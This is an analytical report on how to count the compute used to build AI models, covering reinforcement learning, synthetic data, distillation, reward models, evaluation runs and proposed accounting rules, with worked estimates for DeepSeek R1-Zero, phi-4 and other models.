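That figure underestimates utilisation because the GPU-hours include updates, scoring and other work whose operations the count omits. Adding 6P of training for every 2P of generation would bring it to about 4%, and the updates also processed earlier text that the model did not newly generate, which would raise the figure further. Even 4% is within the range in Denain and Wu's appendix and just below the range in their main text.

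### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. A footnote in a 2025 post by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gives the share as one-fifth, without showing the calculation.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) confirms the GPU-hours behind the 3.75%. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours, which its cost table lists as 101,000 GPU-hours. The table covers only the work on R1 and R1-Zero, so the pre-training figure used to calculate the 3.75% must come from another source. The percentage implies that pre-training took about 2.7 million GPU-hours.

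That total is plausible. The paper describes a base model with 37 billion active parameters, pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Completing them in 2.7 million H800 hours would require about 35% utilisation, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training.

The one-fifth figure is too high by the same check. A fifth of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in pre-training is 6.6 × 10²³. If all 512 chips had run at their 16-bit peak for the full 198 hours, they would have done 3.6 × 10²³, or 11% of pre-training. At the higher 8-bit speed that Denain and Wu use, the maximum would be 5.5 × 10²³, or 17%, and real runs fall well short of both maximums.

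Counting operations from the tokens gives a much smaller number still. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps (8,000 according to the footnote) with 512 answers per step, or 5.3 million answers in total, and used each answer once. Each token took about 10P operations: 2P to generate it, 2P to compare it with a frozen reference copy of the model, and 6P for the update. Simple rules scored the answers, so the count includes nothing for scoring.

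Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached its limit, the run would have taken 7.8 × 10²² operations. The average answer was certainly shorter. When DeepSeek later collected worked solutions from a related model to use as training data, they averaged about 6,100 tokens for mathematics and 7,400 for code. At an average of 7,000 tokens, the run would have taken 1.4 × 10²² operations.

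| Basis for the estimate | Operations in reinforcement learning | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of pre-training | 6.6 × 10²³ | 20% |
| All GPU-hours at 16-bit peak speed | 3.6 × 10²³ | 11% |
| Every answer at the length limit | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.4% |
| GPU-hours at 5–20% utilisation | 1.8–7.2 × 10²² | 0.5–2.2% |
| GPU-hours at 1–10% utilisation | 0.4–3.6 × 10²² | 0.1–1.1% |
| Answers averaging 7,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.4% |

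The token counts leave out the extra operations that long contexts need. In the 4-billion-parameter model above, an answer of 65,536 tokens takes 3.4 times as many operations as the estimate of 2P per token. A correction of that size would raise the 2.4% to about 8%, still far short of one-fifth. The correction would be smaller for answers of 7,000 tokens.

The run therefore most likely used well under 1% as many operations as pre-training, but nearly 4% as many GPU-hours. An average of 7,000 tokens implies utilisation of about 4%, compared with about 35% in pre-training, which explains the gap.

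Measured in operations, reinforcement learning would have to grow about 240-fold to match pre-training, rather than the 25-fold estimated earlier, because it starts from 0.4% of the operations.

### Two GPU-hour ledgers

Raj and colleagues report GPU-hours for each stage of their model, and measured utilisation for the four largest. They started from an open Nvidia model, enlarged its vocabulary for Indian scripts and continued its pre-training, so their GPU-hours exclude Nvidia's original pre-training.

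| Stage | GPU-hours | Measured utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the model to the new vocabulary | 139 | – |
| Continued pre-training, broad mixture of text | 25,147 | 25% |
| Continued pre-training, higher-quality text | 4,988 | 26% |
| Continued pre-training, very long documents | 4,977 | 27% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17,205 | 31–33% |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 | – |
| Converting the model to 8-bit numbers | 8 | – |

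GPU-hours and operations give different comparisons even between training stages. Supervised fine-tuning took 68% as many GPU-hours as the broad stage of pre-training but about 86% as many operations, because its utilisation was higher. Work on very long documents had slightly higher utilisation than work on shorter texts, but each GPU processed about 40% fewer tokens per second because each token needed more operations.

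Reinforcement learning took 763 GPU-hours, 1.4% of the hours in the table. The released run had 40 steps, with 2,048 answers kept in each. At the last step, the median answer was about 2,500 tokens long, and 95% of answers were shorter than about 10,300. Even if every answer in the run had been 10,300 tokens long, generating and training on them would have taken about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than 1% of what the GPUs could have done in those hours at peak speed, and about 0.04% of the operations in the rest of the table.

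This estimate omits prompts, replies from tools and discarded answers. But even if every kept sequence had filled the limit of 49,152 tokens, the same formulas would give a utilisation of only about 4%.

One possible explanation is the batch size. The saved configuration specifies 256 GPUs, so each would have had about eight answers to generate per step. In the 32-billion-parameter example, a chip generating eight answers uses at most about 2% of its arithmetic capacity. Spreading a small batch over many chips finishes the run sooner, in this case in about three hours, but uses more GPU-hours per operation.

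In *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 with failed attempts, while continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation (another form of post-training) together took 327. Without the failed attempts, reinforcement learning was 84% of the total. This split is very different from the Indian-language model's, mostly because of how much other training each team did. Raj and colleagues used more than 50,000 GPU-hours on the other stages.

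Reinforcement learning took 84% of the Cantonese model's GPU-hours but may have done less than half of the operations. If each GPU-hour of reinforcement learning did a ninth as many operations as a GPU-hour of the other training, roughly the ratio estimated for R1-Zero, its share of the operations would be about 37%.

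## How much compute do synthetic data and distillation use, and to which model does it belong?

In reinforcement learning, the model that writes the samples also learns from them, so it is clear which model the computation belongs to. Synthetic data and distillation usually involve two models, sometimes at different companies. Counting the computation then requires estimating how much went into the model that supplies the data and deciding whether any of it belongs in the total for the model that learns from that data.

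### From a prompt to a training corpus

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes an elaborate pipeline that Microsoft built for phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. The pipeline starts from seeds, which are passages from web pages, books and code, along with questions collected from websites. A model wrote several independent answers to each question. The researchers dropped questions whose answers all agreed, since these were probably too easy, and questions whose answers had nothing in common, since these were probably too hard or unclear.

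The researchers then used prompts in several stages to turn the seeds into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks. A model criticised and rewrote its own drafts, and the researchers ran tests on the code it wrote. The finished corpus had 50 types of synthetic data. A page in it may have taken several drafts and critiques that no model trained on.

Other pipelines have a single stage. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, math problems or lists of questions and answers. The released dataset, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens.

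### Operations spent on writing

Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on one takes about six. Suppose the model that writes has T active parameters and the model that learns has S. The learner trains on each kept token n times, and the developer keeps a share k of everything written. Then

generation / training = T / (3 × S × n × k)

If the generating model is the same size as the model being trained, no text is discarded, and training makes one pass over the text, generation takes a third as many operations as training, or 25% of the total. The share is the same in the simplest case of reinforcement learning. A larger generating model or stricter filtering raises the ratio, and repeated training on the same text lowers it. This estimate leaves out the operations needed to read the prompts.

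A model with 1.7 billion parameters generated the FinePhrase dataset. Niklaus and colleagues used models with 1.2 billion parameters for most of their tests. Generating the dataset would have taken about 47% as many operations as training a model of that size on all of it once.

Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4, but it doesn't show the calculation. Pre-training on 10 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, at six operations per parameter per token, so a quarter would be 2.1 × 10²³. Abdin and colleagues put the synthetic text at about 400 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, GPT-4o would need about 260 billion active parameters to use that much compute generating them.

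A table of data sources in the same report lists a combined 580 billion tokens of synthetic text and rewritten web pages. With that total, the teacher would need only about 180 billion parameters. Counting the compute spent on reading seeds and writing rejected drafts would lower either figure. Epoch AI's estimate is plausible, but it rests on a guess about the teacher's size because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o.

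The ratio would have been far higher if phi-4 had trained on each token once. It went through the synthetic text 13.8 times and the rewritten web pages 5.2 times, and these two sources supplied 55% of its training tokens. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example because so much of its training data was synthetic, but the volume of that data wasn't extreme. Niklaus and colleagues mention that an earlier project, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens.

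### GPU-hours spent on writing

Niklaus and colleagues compare what it took to generate four open datasets, all on Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Dataset | Model that wrote it | Tokens | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 2.5 million |
| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 | 20 million |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | About 352,000 | About 1.1 million |
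| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | About 14,700 | About 33.1 million |

REWIRE took 24 times as many GPU-hours as FinePhrase to produce less text, mainly because the model that wrote its text was about 40 times as large. Counting two operations per parameter for each token, generation used about 3% of the GPUs' peak capacity for FinePhrase and between 4% and 5% for REWIRE. The estimate for DeepSeek's R1-Zero run is 4%, so the gap between peak capacity and operations counted is similar in reinforcement learning.

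The extra hours of generation may have done little to improve the trained model. Niklaus and colleagues varied the size of the generator from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the models trained on its text stopped improving once the generator reached about 1 billion. Their set-ups used from 8 GPU-days to more than 15 GPU-months. They studied rewriting web pages to train models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to hard reasoning problems, which the generator has to solve. But it does mean that generation compute is a poor guide to how much a model gained from the data.

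Published totals also depend on what the developers include. SYNTH's developers give a higher figure than the table does. *It's All Training* (2026) reports 6,145 GPU-hours for the final corpus and 16,044 for the whole project, including development. Of the larger total, 10,804 hours went into generation and 4,936 into training. None of these figures includes the calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that produced training examples for the pipeline's helper models.

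*It's All Training* converts the 6,145 hours into 4.4 × 10²¹ operations by assuming 20% utilisation. If utilisation was about 4%, as the estimates for the other two datasets suggest, the corpus took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations.

### Discarded text

REWIRE, the method in *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), makes use of web pages that quality filters normally discard. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B work out the purpose of each page and write a better version. A small classifier then scored the new versions, and the researchers kept only the top 10%.

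Their largest test started from 345 billion tokens of web pages and kept 34.5 billion tokens of rewritten text, so the full rewritten pool must have been about as long as the original. Generating that pool would take about 4.8 × 10²² operations. The student, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 138 billion tokens of mixed rewritten and ordinary text, which takes about 5.8 × 10²¹ operations. Generation therefore took about eight times as many operations as training if the count includes everything the large model wrote, or about 0.8 times as many if it includes only the text the researchers kept.

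Nguyen and colleagues were simulating a shortage of good text. In their tests, the student did best on a mixture of rewritten and ordinary text. At this scale, it did better than a student that had twice as much ordinary text available. A developer with a larger student, or several students, would spread the same generation compute over more training compute.

Developers of coding data usually keep a larger share. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) is a dataset of attempts at programming tasks by an AI agent, which could run commands and edit files for up to 100 steps. The company generated four or eight attempts per task and kept the 155,144 of 258,134 (60%) whose final code passed all the tests. Failed attempts took more steps on average, so the discarded 40% accounted for about 46% of the steps, based on the company's published step counts.

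Together AI reports keeping 43% and 48% of attempts for two similar datasets. Prime Intellect, a company that pools computers from contributors around the world, collected two million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and put 900,000 of them in its main training set (*SYNTHETIC-1 Release*, 2025). It also published a dataset for preference training that pairs correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. An answer that fails the filter for one kind of training can therefore be useful in another, so answers counted as discarded may still be used later.

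It is also unclear which tokens to count for agent data. Before each step, an agent has to read everything it has done so far, and the inference engine already has stored results for most of it. Together AI reports that Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 35 billion active parameters, generated 2.91 billion tokens and read 452 billion, with about 90% of the tokens read coming from stored results. Together AI used the successful attempts to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model, which performed best after about three passes over the data. That training took about 4.0 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the extra work for long contexts.

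| Tokens included in the count | Number | Operations | Compared with the fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 2.9 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 5% |
| Written, and read for the first time | 46 billion | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| Written, and every token read | 455 billion | 3.2 × 10²² | 790% |

The middle row is closest to the arithmetic the chips did. The last row overstates it, because reading a stored result takes almost no new arithmetic. But stored tokens made up about $102,000 of the $130,000 total at the prices Together AI used, so an estimate of compute based on the bill would be very inaccurate.

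### Output that a token count misses

A model's output can affect training without becoming training text, as with the practice environments that Moonshot AI generated for Kimi K2. Epoch AI points out that these environments determine how the model learns, but current rules for counting operations do not clearly cover them.

Suppose a model writes an environment, consisting of a task, its tools and its rubric, in 3,000 tokens, and the developer then collects 500 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. The environment's length is equal to 0.03% of the 10 million tokens in the attempts. Leaving it out would barely change the operation count, even though every attempt depends on it. The count would also miss every environment that the developer generated and rejected. If a model simulates the tools, each attempt needs more forward passes to generate the tools' replies, which the trained model did not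 write.

phi-4's post-training shows the opposite problem, where a large amount of sampling leaves very little text. Abdin and colleagues looked for single tokens that decide whether an answer ends up right. To test a token, they had a model continue the answer many times from that point and measured how often it reached the correct result. In one illustration they used 529 continuations after every token. If each continuation had 500 tokens, a single estimate would need about 265,000.

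The search then yields a pair of tokens, one better and one worse, with the text that comes before them. The first round of preference training used about 250,000 such pairs. A developer who estimated the compute from the size of that dataset would leave out nearly all of it.

### The three costs of distillation

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run the teacher and train the student. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count only the student's training. For Meta's two smaller Llama 4 models, that would leave out the compute used to train and run their teacher, Behemoth.

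Suppose, as an invented example, that a teacher has 300 billion active parameters, a student has 20 billion, and each trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training the teacher takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Running the teacher over all of the student's text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, a third as much, because it needs only the forward pass. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10²⁴. The student's own training is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but counting the teacher's forward passes would put the student above it.

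The GPU-hours needed to run the teacher depend on whether it computes probabilities for existing text or writes new text. Computing probabilities for existing text uses the chips about as efficiently as training does. Writing new text takes the same number of operations per token but many more GPU-hours.

Running the teacher can also add almost no compute. Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" one of the smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick. In codistillation the teacher and student train over the same period, so a forward pass run to train the teacher can also supply the student's targets. It is then unclear whether to count that pass toward the teacher or the student.

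### Dividing a teacher among its students

A student model's training compute is a poor measure of the compute it took to make the student capable. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. In a separate article, Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its synthetic data.

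To compare the answers, suppose the invented teacher above has two students of the same size, and the developer releases all three models. The chips did 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total.

| What each student's count includes | Count per student | Sum for the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 0.24 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Its own training and running the teacher | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
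| The same, plus a third of the teacher's training | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 13.7 × 10²⁵ |

Counting the teacher in full for each student doubles the sum, because the same run appears three times. Counting only the students' own training leaves out more than a third of the compute. The other two rules give the right sum, but dividing the teacher's training equally has a practical problem, because the shares change whenever the developer distils another model. SYNTH's developers divided the compute for their corpus among the four models they trained on it, which comes to about 1,540 GPU-hours each. *It's All Training* notes that generation's share shrinks with every further model that uses the corpus. The first model's compute would therefore appear to fall after its training had finished.

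Double counting is a serious error in an estimate of how much compute a company or country uses, but it matters much less for a threshold, which applies to one model at a time. If the threshold is meant to identify models that may be dangerous, the count for a student that inherited most of its teacher's abilities should arguably include the teacher's compute. But a full count also includes the teacher's compute for models that learned very little from their teachers. SYNTH's makers tested their corpus on models with 600 million parameters. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote examples for the helper models, a full count would add the entire training run of Gemini 2.5 Pro to each 600-million-parameter model.

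A teacher may also be a model that another company released for free. NVIDIA describes generating post-training data with open models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and filtering the results heavily. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would exempt such free, openly available resources, partly because anyone can already use them and partly because records of how they were made are unreliable. They suggest still counting resources that the same developer released shortly before, perhaps within six months, because otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and leave its compute out.

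Outsiders often don't know whether a model had a teacher. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that no larger or more expensive model had any part in the training. Without such a statement, an estimate like this might cover only a fraction of the compute behind a model.

### The $6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3

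Casper and colleagues want developers to count all compute spent upstream of the finished model, including on teacher models, because a narrow count lets developers make a model look cheap. For example, they write that DeepSeek produced DeepSeek-V3 partly by distilling the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, but that the widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the compute spent on training R1. They think this made the project look far less costly than it was.

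The figures in DeepSeek's paper on R1 suggest a smaller omission. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $200,000 at $2 an hour, which is 3% of $6 million. R1's own training used additional compute. Both models started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training is already included in the $6 million. At the same price, the 2.7 million GPU-hours estimated earlier for that pre-training would cost $5.4 million. Adding the full cost of R1 to V3's budget would therefore count the pre-training twice.

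DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so any R1 model that served as a teacher for V3 must have been an earlier version. Abdin and colleagues mention such a version, a preview called DeepSeek-R1-Lite, in their December 2024 report. If DeepSeek built it on an older base model, its upstream compute would include that model's pre-training, which the published figures for R1 do not cover.

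Casper and colleagues are right that the $6 million covers one model's training, not everything that went into it. Whether the omitted teacher model was a large cost depends on its base model and on whether the count should include that base model.

### Teachers behind another company's API

A developer can also use a teacher that it neither owns nor can download by sending requests through an API, the interface companies use to sell access to their models. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation happens within one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. Adversarial distillation often involves covert access and breaks the provider's terms. The computation is the same in both. The Forum acknowledges that the methods also have harmless uses, which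 makes abuse hard to detect.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting abilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. MiniMax concentrated on coding by agents and on tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a rubric.

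These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as an argument for them. It says it traced each campaign through network addresses and account data and that other companies saw the same activity. It gives no token counts, so the compute involved is unknown.

The MiniMax campaign is roughly comparable to CoderForge-Preview, which Together AI produced with a similar number of requests (15.6 million), also for coding agents. If MiniMax's exchanges were similar to those requests, Claude wrote between 2 and 3 billion tokens for the campaign. Even if Claude has ten times as many active parameters as Together AI's teacher, the campaign would have taken less than 3 × 10²² operations, or about 0.3% of the EU threshold. The exchanges may have been longer than Together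 AI's requests, but they would have needed to average about 31,000 output tokens each to match the 400 billion tokens of phi-4's synthetic data.

On this estimate, adding the compute used to run Claude to MiniMax's total would barely change it. Training Claude took more compute, but MiniMax has no way of knowing how much. Casper and colleagues propose that developers who buy access estimate the compute from the price they paid and the market value of compute. They also propose a threshold for money spent, because invoices are easier to check than another company's operations. Neither method would capture the compute used to train the teacher model, since customers pay only a small part of the cost of training it.

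A company that learns from others' models should need fewer experiments of its own, so final training runs should take a larger share of its R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate this share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 9.6% for OpenAI, and they consider the difference consistent with Anthropic's report. The evidence is weak because the comparison covers only three companies, and without its video models MiniMax's share could be as low as 12.2%, close to OpenAI's.

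Anthropic's own records would probably list the compute used to answer distillation requests as serving. The resellers that provide access to Claude in China mix these requests with those of ordinary customers, and one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts to tell the two kinds of request apart, because a single request for training data can look just like a customer's.

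## How should compute spent on judging models and their samples be counted?

A model can contribute to another model's training by grading text as well as by writing it. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade text. Developers also run evaluations to judge whole models. The operations test classes nearly all of this work as inference. But the scores for samples are used directly in the next parameter update, while evaluation results normally go to people who decide what to do with the model.

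### How a reward model learns to score

For many mathematics and coding tasks, a short program can score samples using almost no compute. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for *CantoneseLLM v2*, rule-based scoring took about 11 seconds in each 150-step run, while the whole computation took 2.7 hours for the smaller model and 4.0 hours for the larger.

For answers that no program can check, developers can use a reward model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe how developers train one. A language model first writes several answers to each of many questions, and people or another model label them. If the labels say which of two answers is better, developers commonly train the reward model to minimise this loss:

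loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ is the reward model's score for the better answer, r⁻ is its score for the worse one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are 1.0 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.17.

Reducing this loss changes the reward model's parameters, so it counts as training under the operations test, even if the developer never releases the reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that writing and labelling the example answers can cost more than the training, especially if each reasoning step needs its own label. Some reward models also learn by reinforcement learning, which requires its own rollouts and scoring.

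Epoch AI argues that regulators overlook the compute spent on judging models and their samples, even though the quality of the scores determines what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. The European Commission's guidelines, for example, exclude reward-model training from the count. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

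Reward models raise the same problem as teacher models in distillation, because a developer can reuse one across several training runs. Developers also use reward models to filter synthetic data and to pick the best of several answers for a customer. The compute that went into one reward model may therefore belong partly to several trained models and partly to serving.

### Scoring every rollout

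Liu and colleagues give the cost of scoring in reinforcement learning as a product:

scoring cost = updates × prompts per update × rollouts per prompt × cost of one score

The main run in *RubricEM* (2026), which trains a model on questions without checkable answers, used 32 questions per update and eight rollouts per question. A separate language model, the judge, scored each rollout, giving 358,400 scores over the 1,400 updates that produced the reported model. The judge also wrote a marking rubric for every question in every batch, which added 44,800 calls.

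Scoring a sample is inference, because the judge's parameters stay fixed. But the trained model's update depends on the scores, so a rule that counts rollouts as training because the model learns from them should count scoring too.

The number of operations needed to score an answer depends on how the judge works. If the reward model is as large as the trained model and each token gets one training pass, judging takes a fifth of the operations. That share rises to a third if the reward model also writes a critique as long as the answer. Writing the critique could take about as many GPU-hours as writing the answer. Some judges score each step of an answer separately and reread the text from the beginning each time. For an answer with 20 equal steps, they read 10.5 times as many tokens as they would in a single pass, unless they store their earlier results.

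Published figures for the compute used for judging vary widely. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that adding a judge lengthened training from 8.8 to 11.7 hours, an increase of a third. The judge also raised the number of GPUs from four to five, so the total rose from 35.2 to 58.5 GPU-hours, an increase of two-thirds. In *RLAR* (2026), eight Nvidia H100s did the training and eight older A100s ran only reward models. The reward models had half the GPUs but only about a quarter of the combined peak speed.

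Judging can add time even when it overlaps with the rollouts. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a training setup for computer-use agents in which the judge starts before the agent has finished. Each round of interaction took 48.8 seconds on average, of which 7.9 seconds were overhead, mostly waiting for the judge.

Training with a judge that uses less compute can produce a better model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts with a classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger judge used 24.98 hours of judging time and the classifier 2.33, yet the model trained with the classifier scored higher on a science test (0.643 against 0.594). *PAIR* (2026) calculates scores from numbers that the language model has already produced. It estimates that scoring a large run would take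 2.5 minutes, compared with about 107 GPU-hours for a language model as judge. As with synthetic data, the compute spent on judging is a poor measure of how much a model gained from it.

Published training totals often leave out the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports about 11,300 H100 GPU-hours for training the main models. That total excludes the judges, some of which ran on the researchers' own machines and others behind commercial APIs. The omitted compute can be large. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, scoring eight suggestions for one problem takes 1,024 attempts by a frozen model and 1,024 calls to a judge before a single update to the small model being trained.

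### What evaluation runs cost

Marking also adds to the cost of evaluation runs. PaperBench, a test in which an AI agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per run, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The attempts cost $400 per paper with OpenAI's o1 model, and marking costs $66 per paper with the smaller o3-mini. If o1 did the marking, it would cost about $830 per paper, about twice as much as the attempts.

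Other recent tests cost less per run. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for three leading models on five agent benchmarks, mostly for software engineering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives the cost of a suite of ten tests. *Risky-Bench* (2026) measures whether agents behave unsafely, and *EarthVerse* (2026) tests them on earth science and natural hazards.

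| Evaluation | Cost of one run per model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-Bench, about 1,000 attempts | $50–500 | *Risky-Bench* |
| Five agent benchmarks, 54–517 tasks each | $64–2,270 per benchmark | Shi and colleagues |
| Artificial Analysis suite, Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,486 | The Decoder |
| EarthVerse, ten models | $43–3,272 | *EarthVerse* |
| PaperBench, 20 papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

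Dollars are a poor measure of computation. In EarthVerse, Claude Fable 5 cost 74 times as much to test as DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the DeepSeek model used 2.4 times as many tokens. Prices also fall quickly. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis suite falls about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold.

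Developers usually run a test more than once. Shi and colleagues write that one development cycle may include dozens of benchmark runs, as a team changes prompts, software and versions of the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at every reasoning setting, and the average cost per task was $0.82 at the lowest setting and $3.26 at the highest. Pythia, a set of 16 open models for studying training, has 154 saved checkpoints per model, or 2,464 in total. Hugging Face cites a finding that testing all the checkpoints of small models like these can take more compute than pre-training them.

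Agent tests have also become longer. The UK's AI Security Institute used to allow 2.5 million tokens per task in its cyber tests, according to its *More compute, more capability*. The institute has since tested models with 50 million and more than 100 million tokens. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing software from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens.

These amounts are still small compared with the compute used to pre-train a leading model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 58 million tokens during the Artificial Analysis suite. If it had 300 billion active parameters, like the hypothetical teacher model above, writing them would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0003% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A hundred tasks at a billion tokens each would take at most about 0.6% of the threshold, and less if the model reused stored results for text it had already read.

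Repeated testing could make the total significant. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agent benchmarks under common conditions, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, or $4,400 per model. Running every test eight times to measure reliability would raise the cost per model to about $36,000. Doing so for 100 checkpoints would cost $3.6 million, or 7% of a $50 million training run. This is an upper-end example, since API prices include the provider's margin and a developer could use cheaper tests for most checkpoints.

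### The case for leaving evaluation out

An evaluation run doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't make the model more capable. Testing also continues after release. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run much the same tests. If all these tests counted, a model's training compute would rise whenever someone tested it. Counting only the developer's tests would mean that developers that tested less reported lower figures.

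Counting evaluation compute could also discourage safety testing, especially thorough tests, which use the most compute. When AISI raised the budget for its cyber tests from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, its estimate of the longest tasks that leading models could reliably complete rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also found that higher token use was associated with higher accuracy on six of its nine benchmarks. A developer that kept its tests short to save compute could therefore miss dangerous abilities.

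The strength of this argument depends on how much testing would add to the count. Risky-Bench uses about 150 million tokens per model, which would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations for a model with 300 billion active parameters. That is about 0.001% of the EU threshold, which would hardly discourage anyone from testing. But leaving out such a small amount also barely affects the accuracy of the total, and it saves developers from logging every test.

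### Where testing becomes part of training

Developers sometimes use test scores to choose which parameters to keep. *CantoneseLLM v2* trained its smaller model in separate runs of 520, 530 and 540 steps and kept the 530-step version, which had the best average score on a benchmark (65.12, against 65.07 and 64.85). For the larger model, it tried eight learning rates, which set the size of each parameter update, and again kept the run with the best average.

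Choosing one of eight runs is a weak form of training, since it gives the developer no more information than three yes-or-no answers. The multiple-choice test used to compare the runs took little compute, and the discarded training runs took more. Each run of the larger model took 199 chip-hours on Google's processors, so producing one model took about 1,590 chip-hours across all eight runs. Both the operations test and the purpose test classify the seven discarded runs as training, but the common convention of counting only the final version leaves them out. Casper and colleagues argue that excluding discarded branches lets developers hide a substantial part of the work.

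Transcripts of tests can also become training data. Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 transcripts of agents attempting benchmark tasks, each labelled as a success or failure. They used them to train small classifiers that predict how an attempt will end, so that evaluators can stop it early. They did not train a language model on the transcripts, but a developer could fine-tune one on the successful attempts, as Together AI did with its coding data. Compute that the developer had recorded as evaluation would then have produced training data.

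This would matter most for large collections of transcripts. The $40,000 spent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid for 21,730 attempts, while Together AI generated 258,134 for its dataset. A counting rule could include the compute for transcripts once a developer trains on them, but the developer would need to have recorded how much compute each test used.

Testing and training can also share an environment. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for *CantoneseLLM v2*, the software tested the model on 64 samples before the first step and after every 25 steps, for a total of 448 test samples beside 19,200 rollouts. The main difference was that only the rollouts led to model updates. The test samples were only about 2% of the total, so how a rule treats them hardly matters here. But a developer that ran far more tests in its training environments could label a large share of its sampling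 as evaluation.

Some evaluations have the model being tested train other models. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 past machine-learning competitions and trains a model for each. In OpenAI's main set-up, this takes 1,800 GPU-hours in total. The backward passes update those small models, not the agent. A developer that identified training by backward passes in its logs would wrongly count these hours as part of the agent's training compute.

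### Exempting work that only reduces risk

Casper and colleagues include testing in their definition of development, so ordinary evaluation would count towards a model's total compute. But they would let developers exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples are testing for national-security risks, removing child sexual abuse material from training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests.

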